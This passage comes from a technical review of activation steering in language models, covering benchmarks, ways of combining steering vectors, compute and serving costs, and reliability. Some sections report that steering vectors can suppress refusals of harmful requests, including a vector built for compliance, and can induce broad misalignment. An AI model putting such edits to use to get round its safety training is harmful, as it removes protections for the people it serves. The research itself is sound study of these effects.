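*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Heyman and Vandeputte tested their edits, provides the broadest comparison of ways to find a steering direction. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of features in existing sparse autoencoders. For each concept, methods that need examples received 72 responses expressing it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

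They scored every method on steering and, where possible, on detection, which means telling texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to evaluate it. A judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

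| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
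| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced *ReFT-r1*, which learns a single vector w for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. The detection score for a token with activation h is w · h, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method adds w to every activation, scaled by the average of the highest detection scores in the text, and adjusts w to make responses that express the concept more probable. A penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero. Once trained, it is ordinary constant steering. It came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but fell far behind at layer 31 of the larger one (0.401 against 1.072).

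ReFT-r1, the difference in means, the sparse autoencoder features and the linear classifier all steer by adding one fixed vector, so the large gaps between them come from the choice of direction. A direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well. The linear classifier was almost the best at detection but nearly useless for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. porby's plan uses the same features to read a condition and to rebuild it, but these results suggest that reading and rebuilding may require different directions.

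Sparse autoencoders score low partly because of how their features are labeled. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label fails the benchmark even if it reliably steers the model towards something else.

Later work supports this explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by an output score, which measures their effect on what the model writes. Selecting features this way nearly tripled the steering scores of sparse autoencoders, making them the best activation-based method at layer 31 of the larger Gemma model. At layer 20, they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next tokens, which raised the average score on Qwen-2.5-3B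 from 0.171 to 0.399. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and treats successful steering as the real test of whether a feature's label is correct.

The dictionaries therefore seem to contain better steering directions than the original benchmark found. But keeping only the features that steer well has a drawback for porby's purposes, because it may leave some concepts without a feature, and a condition that depends on those concepts can't be rebuilt from the dictionary.

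### Removing confounds with covariance

When the texts with and without a property also differ in other ways, the difference in means includes those differences too. One way to remove them is to compare how activations vary for many concepts at once. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, begin with the average activation for a concept and subtract the mean of the averages for all concepts. They then look for directions along which the target concept's activations lie far from this common mean while those of other concepts lie close to it. If S_t is the matrix of squared distances and products of coordinates for the target, and S̄ is the average of such matrices for the other concepts, these directions are the leading eigenvectors of

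S_t − rS̄,

where r sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts. The steering vector is the part of the original difference that lies along these directions.

Suppose the mean squared distance along one direction is 10 for the target concept and 1 for the other concepts, and along a second direction it is 17 for the target and 20 for the others. With r = 1, the differences are 9 and −3, so the method would keep the first direction and discard the second. The target varies more along the second direction than the first, but the other concepts vary along it even more.

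Xenos and colleagues tested this by introducing a confound. For ten AxBench concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The average difference then pointed mostly towards the topic (cosine similarity 0.85), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a similarity of only 0.07 to the topic direction and scored 0.543, 88% of its score with balanced examples.

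On 50 AxBench concepts, the filtered vector scored 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for the standard difference in means and 1.03 for a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filtered vector scored 0.78 and the prompt scored 0.97. Wu and colleagues used a different judge, different prompts and a different selection of concepts, so their scores are not comparable with these, but prompting scored highest in both studies.

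The filtered vector did better than a system prompt in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns and counted replies that were fluent and expressed the concept. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the vector and from 91% to 71% with the prompt. This may be because the model attends less to the prompt as the conversation grows, while the vector's strength stays constant. With only five concepts, the size of the gap is uncertain.

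This filter is less necessary for a trained condition, because measuring the condition's shift on identical text already removes differences in topic. The filter could also remove part of the condition. Suppose the sentences that passed the scorer in conditional training were also more formal than the rest, so the model learned to produce text that is formal as well as harmless when given the "good" token. A vector with formality filtered out may be better for producing harmless text, but it no longer has the same effect as the token.

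## Building new conditions from parts

porby's boldest claim is that parts of old conditions can make up conditions that nobody has trained. The simplest way to combine parts is to add them. If one vector makes a model polite and another makes it formal, adding both should make it polite and formal. This goes wrong when the vectors overlap, and most research on combining edits tries either to avoid the overlap or to replace addition with something else.

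### Why added vectors interfere

Suppose politeness is the vector p = (1, 0) and formality is f = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Assume for simplicity that the later layers measure each property by the activation's dot product with its vector. Adding p then raises politeness by 1 but also formality by 0.6. Adding both vectors gives (1.6, 0.8), which raises each property by 1.6 instead of 1.

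To raise politeness by s and formality by t, one has to add ap + bf, where a and b solve

a + 0.6b = s and 0.6a + b = t.

For s = t = 1, both coefficients are 0.625. To make the model more polite without making it more formal (s = 1, t = 0), a must be 1.5625 and b must be −0.9375. The edit is (1, −0.75), which is 25% longer than p. If the dot product were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the edit would be 3.2 times as long as p, and strong edits tend to make text incoherent. With more than two vectors, there is one equation per vector, and adding a vector can change all the coefficients.

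This correction fixes only the geometry at one layer. It also assumes that the direction used to measure a property can produce it, which the AxBench results make doubtful. The effects of conditions that act through attention don't simply sum, because more attention to one leaves less for the others. Even the sum of two perfect edits can therefore differ from a condition trained on both properties.

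### How well plain addition works

*ORBIT* (2026) points out that steering vectors differ in length and that their relative lengths change from layer to layer, so the longest can dominate the sum. As more vectors are added, the sum's length and direction become hard to control. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares several methods of applying two vectors at once. Every method weakened the traits by at least 15%, many answers were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated. Scaling the vectors to the same length made the text more coherent but made one trait dominate even more.

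One possible remedy is to add each vector at a different layer. *SYNC* (2026) reports that earlier work found this reduces interference, but the results in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* suggest that it can strengthen both traits at once until the text becomes incoherent.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They computed difference-in-means vectors for the language of the answer, for brevity, and for compliance with requests that a model would normally refuse. They tested four chat models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and chose each vector's layer and strength based only on that vector's results. The language vector worked best at an early layer, and the other two at a middle layer.

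Adding the edits for language and compliance together scored higher than a prompt asking for both on all four models. Adding language and brevity generally scored lower than the prompt. Adding all three scored higher than the prompt, though the results varied more between languages. Prompts are a weak baseline for compliance because models often refuse anyway, so the comparison for language and brevity is fairer. However, the brevity score rises with every word cut, so an edit that makes responses too short scores higher.

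Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal, as theirs mostly were. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so vectors for largely unrelated attributes may hardly overlap. Combining vectors may be harder for the parts of a single condition, which probably overlap more. For example, if a "good" tag stands for text that is harmless, polite and formal, one tag could cover all three properties because they go together in the training data.

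### Conceptors

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replace the steering vector with a matrix. They record the activations for a task and compute a *conceptor*, which keeps the directions in which those activations are large and shrinks the others. If the rows of X are n recorded activations, then

R = XᵀX / n, C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹ and h′ = βCh.

Here I is the identity matrix, β rescales the result, and α controls how much the conceptor lets through. Along a direction where the average squared activation is λ, the conceptor keeps a share λ / (λ + α⁻²) of the activation. With α = 1, it keeps 90% where λ is 9 and 10% where λ is 1/9. A conceptor is a "soft" projection because it can keep any share of the activation along a direction, whereas blocking the direction removes all of it.

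Conceptors also allow logical combination:

- NOT C = I − C;
- C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹;
- C₁ OR C₂ is the conceptor for R₁ + R₂, which amounts to pooling the two sets of activations.

The table shows the share that each conceptor keeps in an example with two directions.

| Conceptor | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C₂ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C₁ AND C₂ | 0.82 | 0.10 |
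| C₁ OR C₂ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| NOT C₁ | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors on one-word tasks of the kind used for function vectors, in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. Conceptors beat addition on every task in both models. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller model, GPT-J. The plain method adds the average activation for the task, and the centred method first subtracts the average activation on general text.

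| Task | Addition | Centred addition | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 |
| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| Present to past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

They also built edits for three combined tasks in GPT-J, one of which was finding an antonym and translating it into French. Combining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging the two steering vectors on all three tasks. On French antonyms, the combined conceptor even beat a vector computed directly from examples of the combined task. This directly supports building a new condition from parts, but the test was small, and it isn't obvious why the intersection of two regions should make a model do one task after the other.

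The method may also remove too much information for longer answers. Each conceptor came from 100 prompts, so in its basic form it deletes everything outside a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, out of GPT-J's 4,096. That may not matter for a single word, but a long answer depends on much more information. Postmus and Abreu leave the effect on general capability to future work.

### If-then rules

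Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combine vectors in a different way, using one to detect a situation and another to change behaviour. The *condition vector* c represents a kind of prompt, such as a request for legal advice. The *behaviour vector* v is an ordinary steering vector, in their experiments one for refusal. The rule compares the activation h with c by

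s(h) = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

and adds αv only if s(h) is above a threshold θ. In practice they also apply a squashing function to make the similarities more predictable. If c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5, the activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 and triggers the edit, while (1, 7) has a similarity of 0.14 and doesn't.

A search on training examples sets the layer at which to check the condition, the threshold, and whether the edit applies above or below it. Lee and colleagues tested one rule, "if the prompt is harmful, refuse", on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates in percent for three of their seven models.

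| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without the condition, the same refusal vector made the models refuse harmless prompts too. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the condition vector could have picked up differences in style. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues took 1,300 everyday instructions and had a model rewrite each one to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime. With a condition vector for each topic, they could write rules such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, refuse". Reversing the comparison gives "if not health, refuse", which restricts a model to health. Such restrictions also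 worked on four topics left out of the training examples.

The rules were less reliable when topics were close in meaning. Restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions, which are harder to tell apart from the other topics. Rules that add refusal for some topics and remove it for others could also conflict, which weakened the added refusals.

Rules like these answer part of Dearnaley's objection that a single direction is too simple. In the toy case, a condition moves the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) up and moves (1, −1) and (−1, 1) down, which no constant or linear edit can do. With c = (1, 1), the similarity s(h) is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The rule "add one unit upwards if s(h) is above 0.5, otherwise subtract one unit" produces the required shifts. Joining several conditions with "or" can mark out more complicated regions.

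But such rules don't learn finer detail from more data as well as a classifier does. Lee and colleagues found that their method stops improving after fairly few examples, which they attribute to its reliance on what the model already represents. If no direction in the model separates a lie from an honest report of a lie, changing the threshold won't separate them either. Gating also controls only when to steer, so the method adds the same vector at the same strength whenever a rule applies. This suits a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal better than one that has to vary from sentence to sentence.

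### Vectors from written descriptions

Sums and rules still need a vector for every part. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes a written description, such as "use C++ syntax", and outputs a steering vector. The network is a copy of the steered model, without some of the later layers. The best version also takes the steered model's activations on the user's instruction as input, so the vector depends on both the instruction and the description.

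Sun and colleagues trained the network on up to 16,000 descriptions from AxBench, with 72 instructions for each. Training adjusted the network so that adding the vector it produced at layer 20 made the desired responses more likely. The table gives AxBench scores. ReFT-r1 trains a separate vector for each description, so it has no score on new ones.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, new descriptions | Gemma-2-2B, training descriptions | Gemma-2-9B, new descriptions | Gemma-2-9B, training descriptions |
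|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, with instruction text | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |

On new descriptions, the best version reached 80% of the prompt's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one. It also did better than ReFT-r1 vectors trained specifically for the tested concepts. The version that reads only the description produces one fixed vector per condition, like ordinary constant steering, and reached 49% and 58% of the prompt's score. So letting the edit depend on the context seems to matter as much for new conditions as it did for replacing known prompts.

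Each tenfold increase in the number of training descriptions raised the score on new descriptions by roughly the same amount, so further gains would require ever larger collections. All the descriptions come from the same source, and scores might be lower on longer or subtler ones.

One smaller experiment is closer to porby's idea of learning from old conditions. Sun and colleagues trained the description-only network to reproduce existing ReFT-r1 vectors instead of the desired responses. In a test on ten concepts, it scored 0.375 on new descriptions, against 0.340 with the usual training. A network can apparently learn to make new vectors from a library of old ones about as well as it can from desired responses, though neither score is high.

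With HyperSteer, a new condition needs only a run of the network instead of its own training run. But the network must be trained first, and it has far more adjustable numbers than a single vector and learned from over a million pairs of description and instruction. If that training took as much compute as training 5,000 vectors separately, it would save compute only for someone who needed more than 5,000 conditions. Sun and colleagues report that HyperSteer becomes more compute-efficient than ReFT-r1 as the number of descriptions grows. Prompting needs no such training and still scored higher on new descriptions. HyperSteer also can't supply the conditions that porby thought a prompt might be unable to express, because someone has to describe each condition in words first.

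### Steering tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) have come close to building porby's metatokens. For each of 15 behaviours, they trained one new token to have the same effect as a written instruction. The behaviours concern the answer's language, length in words, number of sentences and use of capitals, all of which a program can check.

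The training is the distillation that porby described, except that it changes only the token's embedding, not the model's weights. Each token can therefore only bring out abilities that the model already has. Radevski and colleagues used 50,000 examples per behaviour and ten wordings of each instruction. Each of their tokens replaces a sentence rather than 30,000 tokens of instructions.

An additional token, trained to work like the word "and", combines behaviours. It stands between two behaviour tokens, and training makes the model respond as it would to both instructions. The behaviour tokens stay fixed at this stage, so the new token has to learn a general way to combine them. A penalty keeps its embedding orthogonal to theirs. The training pairs covered 11 of the 15 behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) had their own tokens but never appeared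 in a pair.

The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-8B that satisfied every requirement. "New" combinations include at least one of those four behaviours. No combination of three appeared in training.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
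| Tokens and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Much of the drop on new combinations comes from weaker individual tokens. Used alone, the tokens for the 11 familiar behaviours succeeded 94.7% of the time, and those for the other four 83.2%. If success on each requirement were independent, familiar pairs would succeed about 90% of the time, and new pairs between 69% and 79%. The measured results fit this well, so joining two tokens seems to lower the success rate very little. For new combinations of three, the same calculation gives between 58% and 75%, and the measured rate was 59.5%, near the bottom of that range.

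When Radevski and colleagues left out the composition token and put three behaviour tokens next to each other, success on new combinations fell to 33.2%. The order of the tokens also matters. With three behaviours, the best and worst orders differed by more than 20 points on average, compared with about 15 for written instructions. Vectors added at the same layer don't have this problem, because their sum is the same in any order.

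On the five other models in the main comparison, the tokens and the written instructions were within three points of each other on new pairs, so the tokens' advantage is not general. On Llama-8B and OLMo-7B, the tokens did slightly worse than the instructions on new combinations of three.

### Whether edits or tokens combine better

Radevski and colleagues also tested ordinary activation steering, which satisfied both requirements of a new pair only 0.5% of the time, against 76.9% for the tokens. This result is weak evidence about how well edits combine, because two vectors that each worked 7% of the time would succeed together in about 0.5% of cases even without interfering. Heyman and Vandeputte's tests with formatting instructions showed that constant steering at one layer is poor at this kind of requirement. The baseline also added all its vectors at layer 10 with one shared strength,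 whereas Kang and colleagues found that each vector needs its own strength.

The comparison is also between trained tokens and vectors computed from averages. Each token was trained on 50,000 examples, and the composition token was trained further to combine them. Adding vectors involves no training that could correct for interference.

So far, trained tokens have a much better record than activation edits at forming new combinations, at least for requirements that a program can check. Tokens may also have a structural advantage, because models are trained on many texts that contain several instructions, and attention can draw on each token separately, while vectors added at one layer merge into a single sum. One could test this by distilling each instruction into a token-specific edit and then training one further edit on pairs, using the same examples as for the tokens. For many formatting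 instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte's edits worked nearly as well as prompts, so the individual edits should be good enough for this test.

Even the tokens support only part of porby's plan. Radevski and colleagues combine whole behaviours that they chose and trained one by one, rather than taking a trained condition apart and building something new from the pieces. One composition token serves all 105 possible pairs of 15 behaviours, so new combinations take little extra training, but a sixteenth behaviour still needs its own training run.

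## What cheap steering would save, and what it can lose

### The cost of creating one condition

porby suggested that building edits out of conditions could be many orders of magnitude faster than training. Whether that is right depends on the kind of training the edit replaces. Two standard estimates allow a comparison. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it over D tokens takes about 2ND. Training takes three times as many because it also works backwards through the model to compute gradients.

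The table applies these estimates to the model Korbak and colleagues used for conditional training, which has 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

| Way to create the condition | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of the vector's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with tags | 3.32 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 250,000 |
| Adding tags late, by fine-tuning | 330 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25,000 |
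| Distilling a prompt into one token | 1 million | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 75 |
| Computing a difference in means | 40,000 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 1 |

The last two token counts are assumptions. For the vector, suppose the conditioned model writes 200 responses of 100 tokens each while a program records its activations. The model then reads the same responses without the condition, for a total of 40,000 tokens. For distillation, suppose a training set of a million tokens, which is modest. Radevski and colleagues used 50,000 examples for each of their steering tokens, and one training pass over 5 million tokens would take 375 times as much compute as making the vector.

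If training uses D tokens and computing the vector uses d, training takes 6ND / 2Nd = 3D/d times as much compute, regardless of the model's size. For a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, this ratio grows to 150 million for pretraining but stays at 75 for distillation. The distillation ratio falls to about 50 if distillation trains only the new token's embedding, because it then doesn't need gradients for the weights.

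So steering saves "many orders of magnitude" compared with pretraining, which is probably the comparison porby meant, since the remark answered a comment about how slow and expensive pretraining with tags is. The saving is less than a hundredfold compared with distillation, which is porby's own way of making a metatoken.

Even the comparison with pretraining is a little unfair, because one run can teach a model many tags, and the developer needs a pretrained model anyway. Dearnaley proposes adding tags in batches to the pretraining runs that developers do from time to time to keep a model's knowledge current. The extra compute for a tag then goes mostly to labelling the data. The toxicity classifier that Korbak and colleagues used also had about 124 million parameters, so running it over the whole training set takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is a third as many as the training run takes,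 and still about 80,000 times as many as the vector takes.

### Searching and judging

After the averaging is done, someone still has to choose the steering vector's layer and strength. For example, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer and measured the effect at seven strengths. They used datasets of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with 40% for computing each vector, 10% for choosing the layer and 50% for testing.

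A similar search on a 12-layer model, with 7 strengths per layer and 100 questions of 100 tokens each, runs the model over 12 × 7 × 100 × 100 = 840,000 tokens. With Korbak and colleagues' model, this takes 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, 21 times as many as computing the vector. Distillation then takes only 3.4 times as many operations as the vector and its search together. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was nearly the same for many datasets, so they fixed one layer for each model. With a fixed layer, only the strength is left to choose, and distillation takes 27 times as many operations as the vector and this shorter search.

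Open-ended answers also need a judge. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that choosing the steering strength usually takes hundreds of sampled responses for every vector. Suppose a judge model with 8 billion parameters grades 300 responses and reads 300 tokens for each, including the question and the grading instructions. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, about twice as many as the whole distillation run. But the judge's computation doesn't grow with the size of the steered model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, distillation would take 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the same judge would add little to the total for steering by comparison. A distilled token also needs testing and some tuning, though it has no strength to choose.

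The more serious problem is that the edits that take the least compute, those calculated from averages, also match conditions worst. The edits that came closest to replacing prompts or reinforcement learning needed gradient descent, so they should be grouped with distillation in the comparison.

For a condition that no model has learned yet, the figure in the table is realistic only if the activation shift can come from a prompt or from contrasting examples. For edits built from parts of old conditions, as porby proposed, that figure is still only a hope.

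### The cost of running a condition

The resources needed to create a condition are separate from those needed to run it. Metatokens and steering vectors both take little compute to run. A metatoken adds one position to the context. In a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for the rest of the model.

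A long prompt takes substantial memory and computation. Suppose this model has 32 layers and, for each token at each layer, stores 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values, at two bytes per number. A prompt of 30,000 tokens then occupies almost 4 gigabytes of memory. Serving software can store these keys and values once and share them between requests that begin with the same prompt, which is called *prefix caching*. But each new token still has to attend to all 30,000 positions, which takes about 4 × 4,096 × 30,000 × 32 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations and roughly doubles the work for each generated token.

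An edit that replaces a long prompt therefore saves a lot of computation at every use, but distilling the prompt into a metatoken saves almost as much. The savings are a good reason to avoid long prompts, but not to prefer edits to trained tokens.

### What it takes to serve edits

Activation edits require access to the model's activations, which a company's ordinary text interface doesn't provide. Only the company, or someone running a model with public weights, can steer this way.

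The serving software also has to support it. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) lists what vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, now does to save time and memory. Several of these features complicate edits:

- *Continuous batching* processes many users' requests together and lets new requests join at any step. An edit meant for one user must change that user's activations and leave the rest of the batch alone.
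- Prefix caching reuses stored keys and values. If an edit applies while the model reads the prompt, the stored vectors differ from the unedited ones, and the server has to keep the two sets apart.
- *Speculative decoding* lets a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If only the large model is steered, it will reject more proposals, and generation slows down.
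- Large models are split across several GPUs, each of which does part of the computation for every layer.

Software support for steering has improved quickly. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of earlier steering frameworks. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that edits activations during generation. The operator sets the vector, layers and strength in a configuration file and can override them for each request. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) steer models that are split across several GPUs by inserting the edit inside each layer's split computation. They steered models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on four GPUs, but their speed comparison concerns recording activations, so it doesn't show how much the edits slow a model down.

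A metatoken needs none of this, because the server processes it like any other token. Constant steering at every token can also avoid the problem, because adding a constant vector is the same as adding a bias. The operator can store the vector in the weights and run the model in any ordinary software. But the edit then applies to every request, and changing it means loading different weights.

### Reliability across inputs

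Tan and colleagues were the first to measure, for many behaviours, how much a vector's effect varies from one question to the next. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's score from that answer's score and measured the slope of this difference against steering strength. If the difference is 0.2 at strength −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.8 at 1, the slope is 0.3. If it is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at the same strengths, the slope is −0.3 and the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

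Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions had them. One trivial cause was the answer's label. Depending on the dataset, models were easier to steer towards the desired answer when it was labelled "A" than "B", or the reverse, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they computed the vectors.

Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The vectors generally kept working when the user's message or the system prompt changed, but less well on average. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually add a condition to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

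Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested whether function vectors and task vectors work beyond the few models used in the original studies. They tried up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least 50%, or at least 90%, of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in the prompt.

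| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47 | 20 |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76 | 52 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 35 |

The search makes a large difference, and it takes a lot of compute. For function vectors, it tried every layer with up to eight different counts of attention heads and eight strengths. That makes 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and testing each on 50 words takes more than 100,000 short runs for one task. Even the results after the search are optimistic, because they use the best setting for each model and task. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architectures that would explain the failures.

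Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of the same kind as Tan and colleagues and found two ways to predict the failures from the activations used to compute a vector. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. In the earlier example, the shifts (2, −1) and (4, 3) have cosine similarities of 0.71 and 0.95 with their average, (3, 1), so they agree fairly well. If the shifts had been (4, 3) and (2, −5), the similarities with their average, (3, −1), would be 0.57 and 0.65, and a constant vector would be less likely to work.

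This is useful for porby's plan because a researcher who has recorded a condition's shifts can calculate their agreement without any steering, before starting a search. Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so choosing better prompts is unlikely to solve the problem. He concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

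A steering vector that fails one test may still work on other questions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in the question. How much they helped depended mainly on the test questions. Some vectors had no effect on the kind of question they were computed from but worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

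These studies are only indirect evidence against porby's conjecture, because a trained condition may also backfire on some inputs. If the "good" token made 5% of sentences worse, an edit that perfectly replicated it would make the same 5% worse. The evidence would be stronger if the studies had also tested a trained token on the same questions and found that it backfired less often than steering did.

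### Lost capability and coherence

An edit can produce the intended behaviour and still damage other abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three ways of setting the edit's strength on Llama-3.3-70B. One of them lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points when it steered the model towards honesty. This method strengthens the edit for tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. In this model, ordinary tokens are on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the method steered harmless text too. It did little damage with a vector for compassion. Another method kept scores on a conversation test close to the unsteered model's for both vectors.

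Standard tests don't catch every kind of damage from steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) amplified and suppressed character traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that answers could become incoherent in ways that knowledge and fluency scores did not predict. Answers collapsed at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when the vector amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. A good benchmark score is therefore not a sufficient check when choosing an edit's strength, and reading or grading whole answers is hard to avoid.

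Steering one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures these side effects on three models by steering each of 67 behaviours and checking all the rest. Similarity between the behaviours' vectors explained at most 23% of the effects. The correction for overlapping vectors that solves one equation for each property relies on this similarity, so it would leave most of the interference in place. The paper presents a different method that ranks the side effects and predicts their sign before anyone steers the model.

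One possible repair is to choose the edit that disturbs the activations least. Ordinary activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a change of the same length can be routine in one direction and very unusual in another. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses measurements of this variation to find the least disruptive edit that reaches a required alignment with a given steering direction and keeps the activation's length the same.

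### Weakened safety behaviour

Edits can also weaken a model's safety training. *Steering Externalities* (2026) finds that even vectors computed from harmless data, for purposes such as consistent formatting, can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such effects to a partial overlap between many steering vectors and the direction that governs refusal.

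*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is the most relevant paper to replacing a trained condition, because its vectors are differences between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original. Adding such a vector can cause broad misalignment on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so the edit can carry over more than the behaviour someone wanted to copy. In one sense this supports the conjecture, since fine-tuning on narrow bad data has the same side effect. Because of this side effect, a model that passed its safety tests without an edit needs testing again with it.

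### Vectors that edit only the prompt

Bao and colleagues propose a fix for two of these problems, the need to search for a steering strength and the loss of capability. Their *prompt-only steering vector* changes the activations at a few prompt tokens and none in the response. Like a metatoken, it affects later tokens only through attention. Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering is similar, but it starts at the end of the prompt and uses vectors computed from averages, whereas Bao and colleagues train theirs.

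They avoid the search by training the strength α together with the direction v. This is harder than it sounds, because the edit is the product αv, and one training step changes it by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv).

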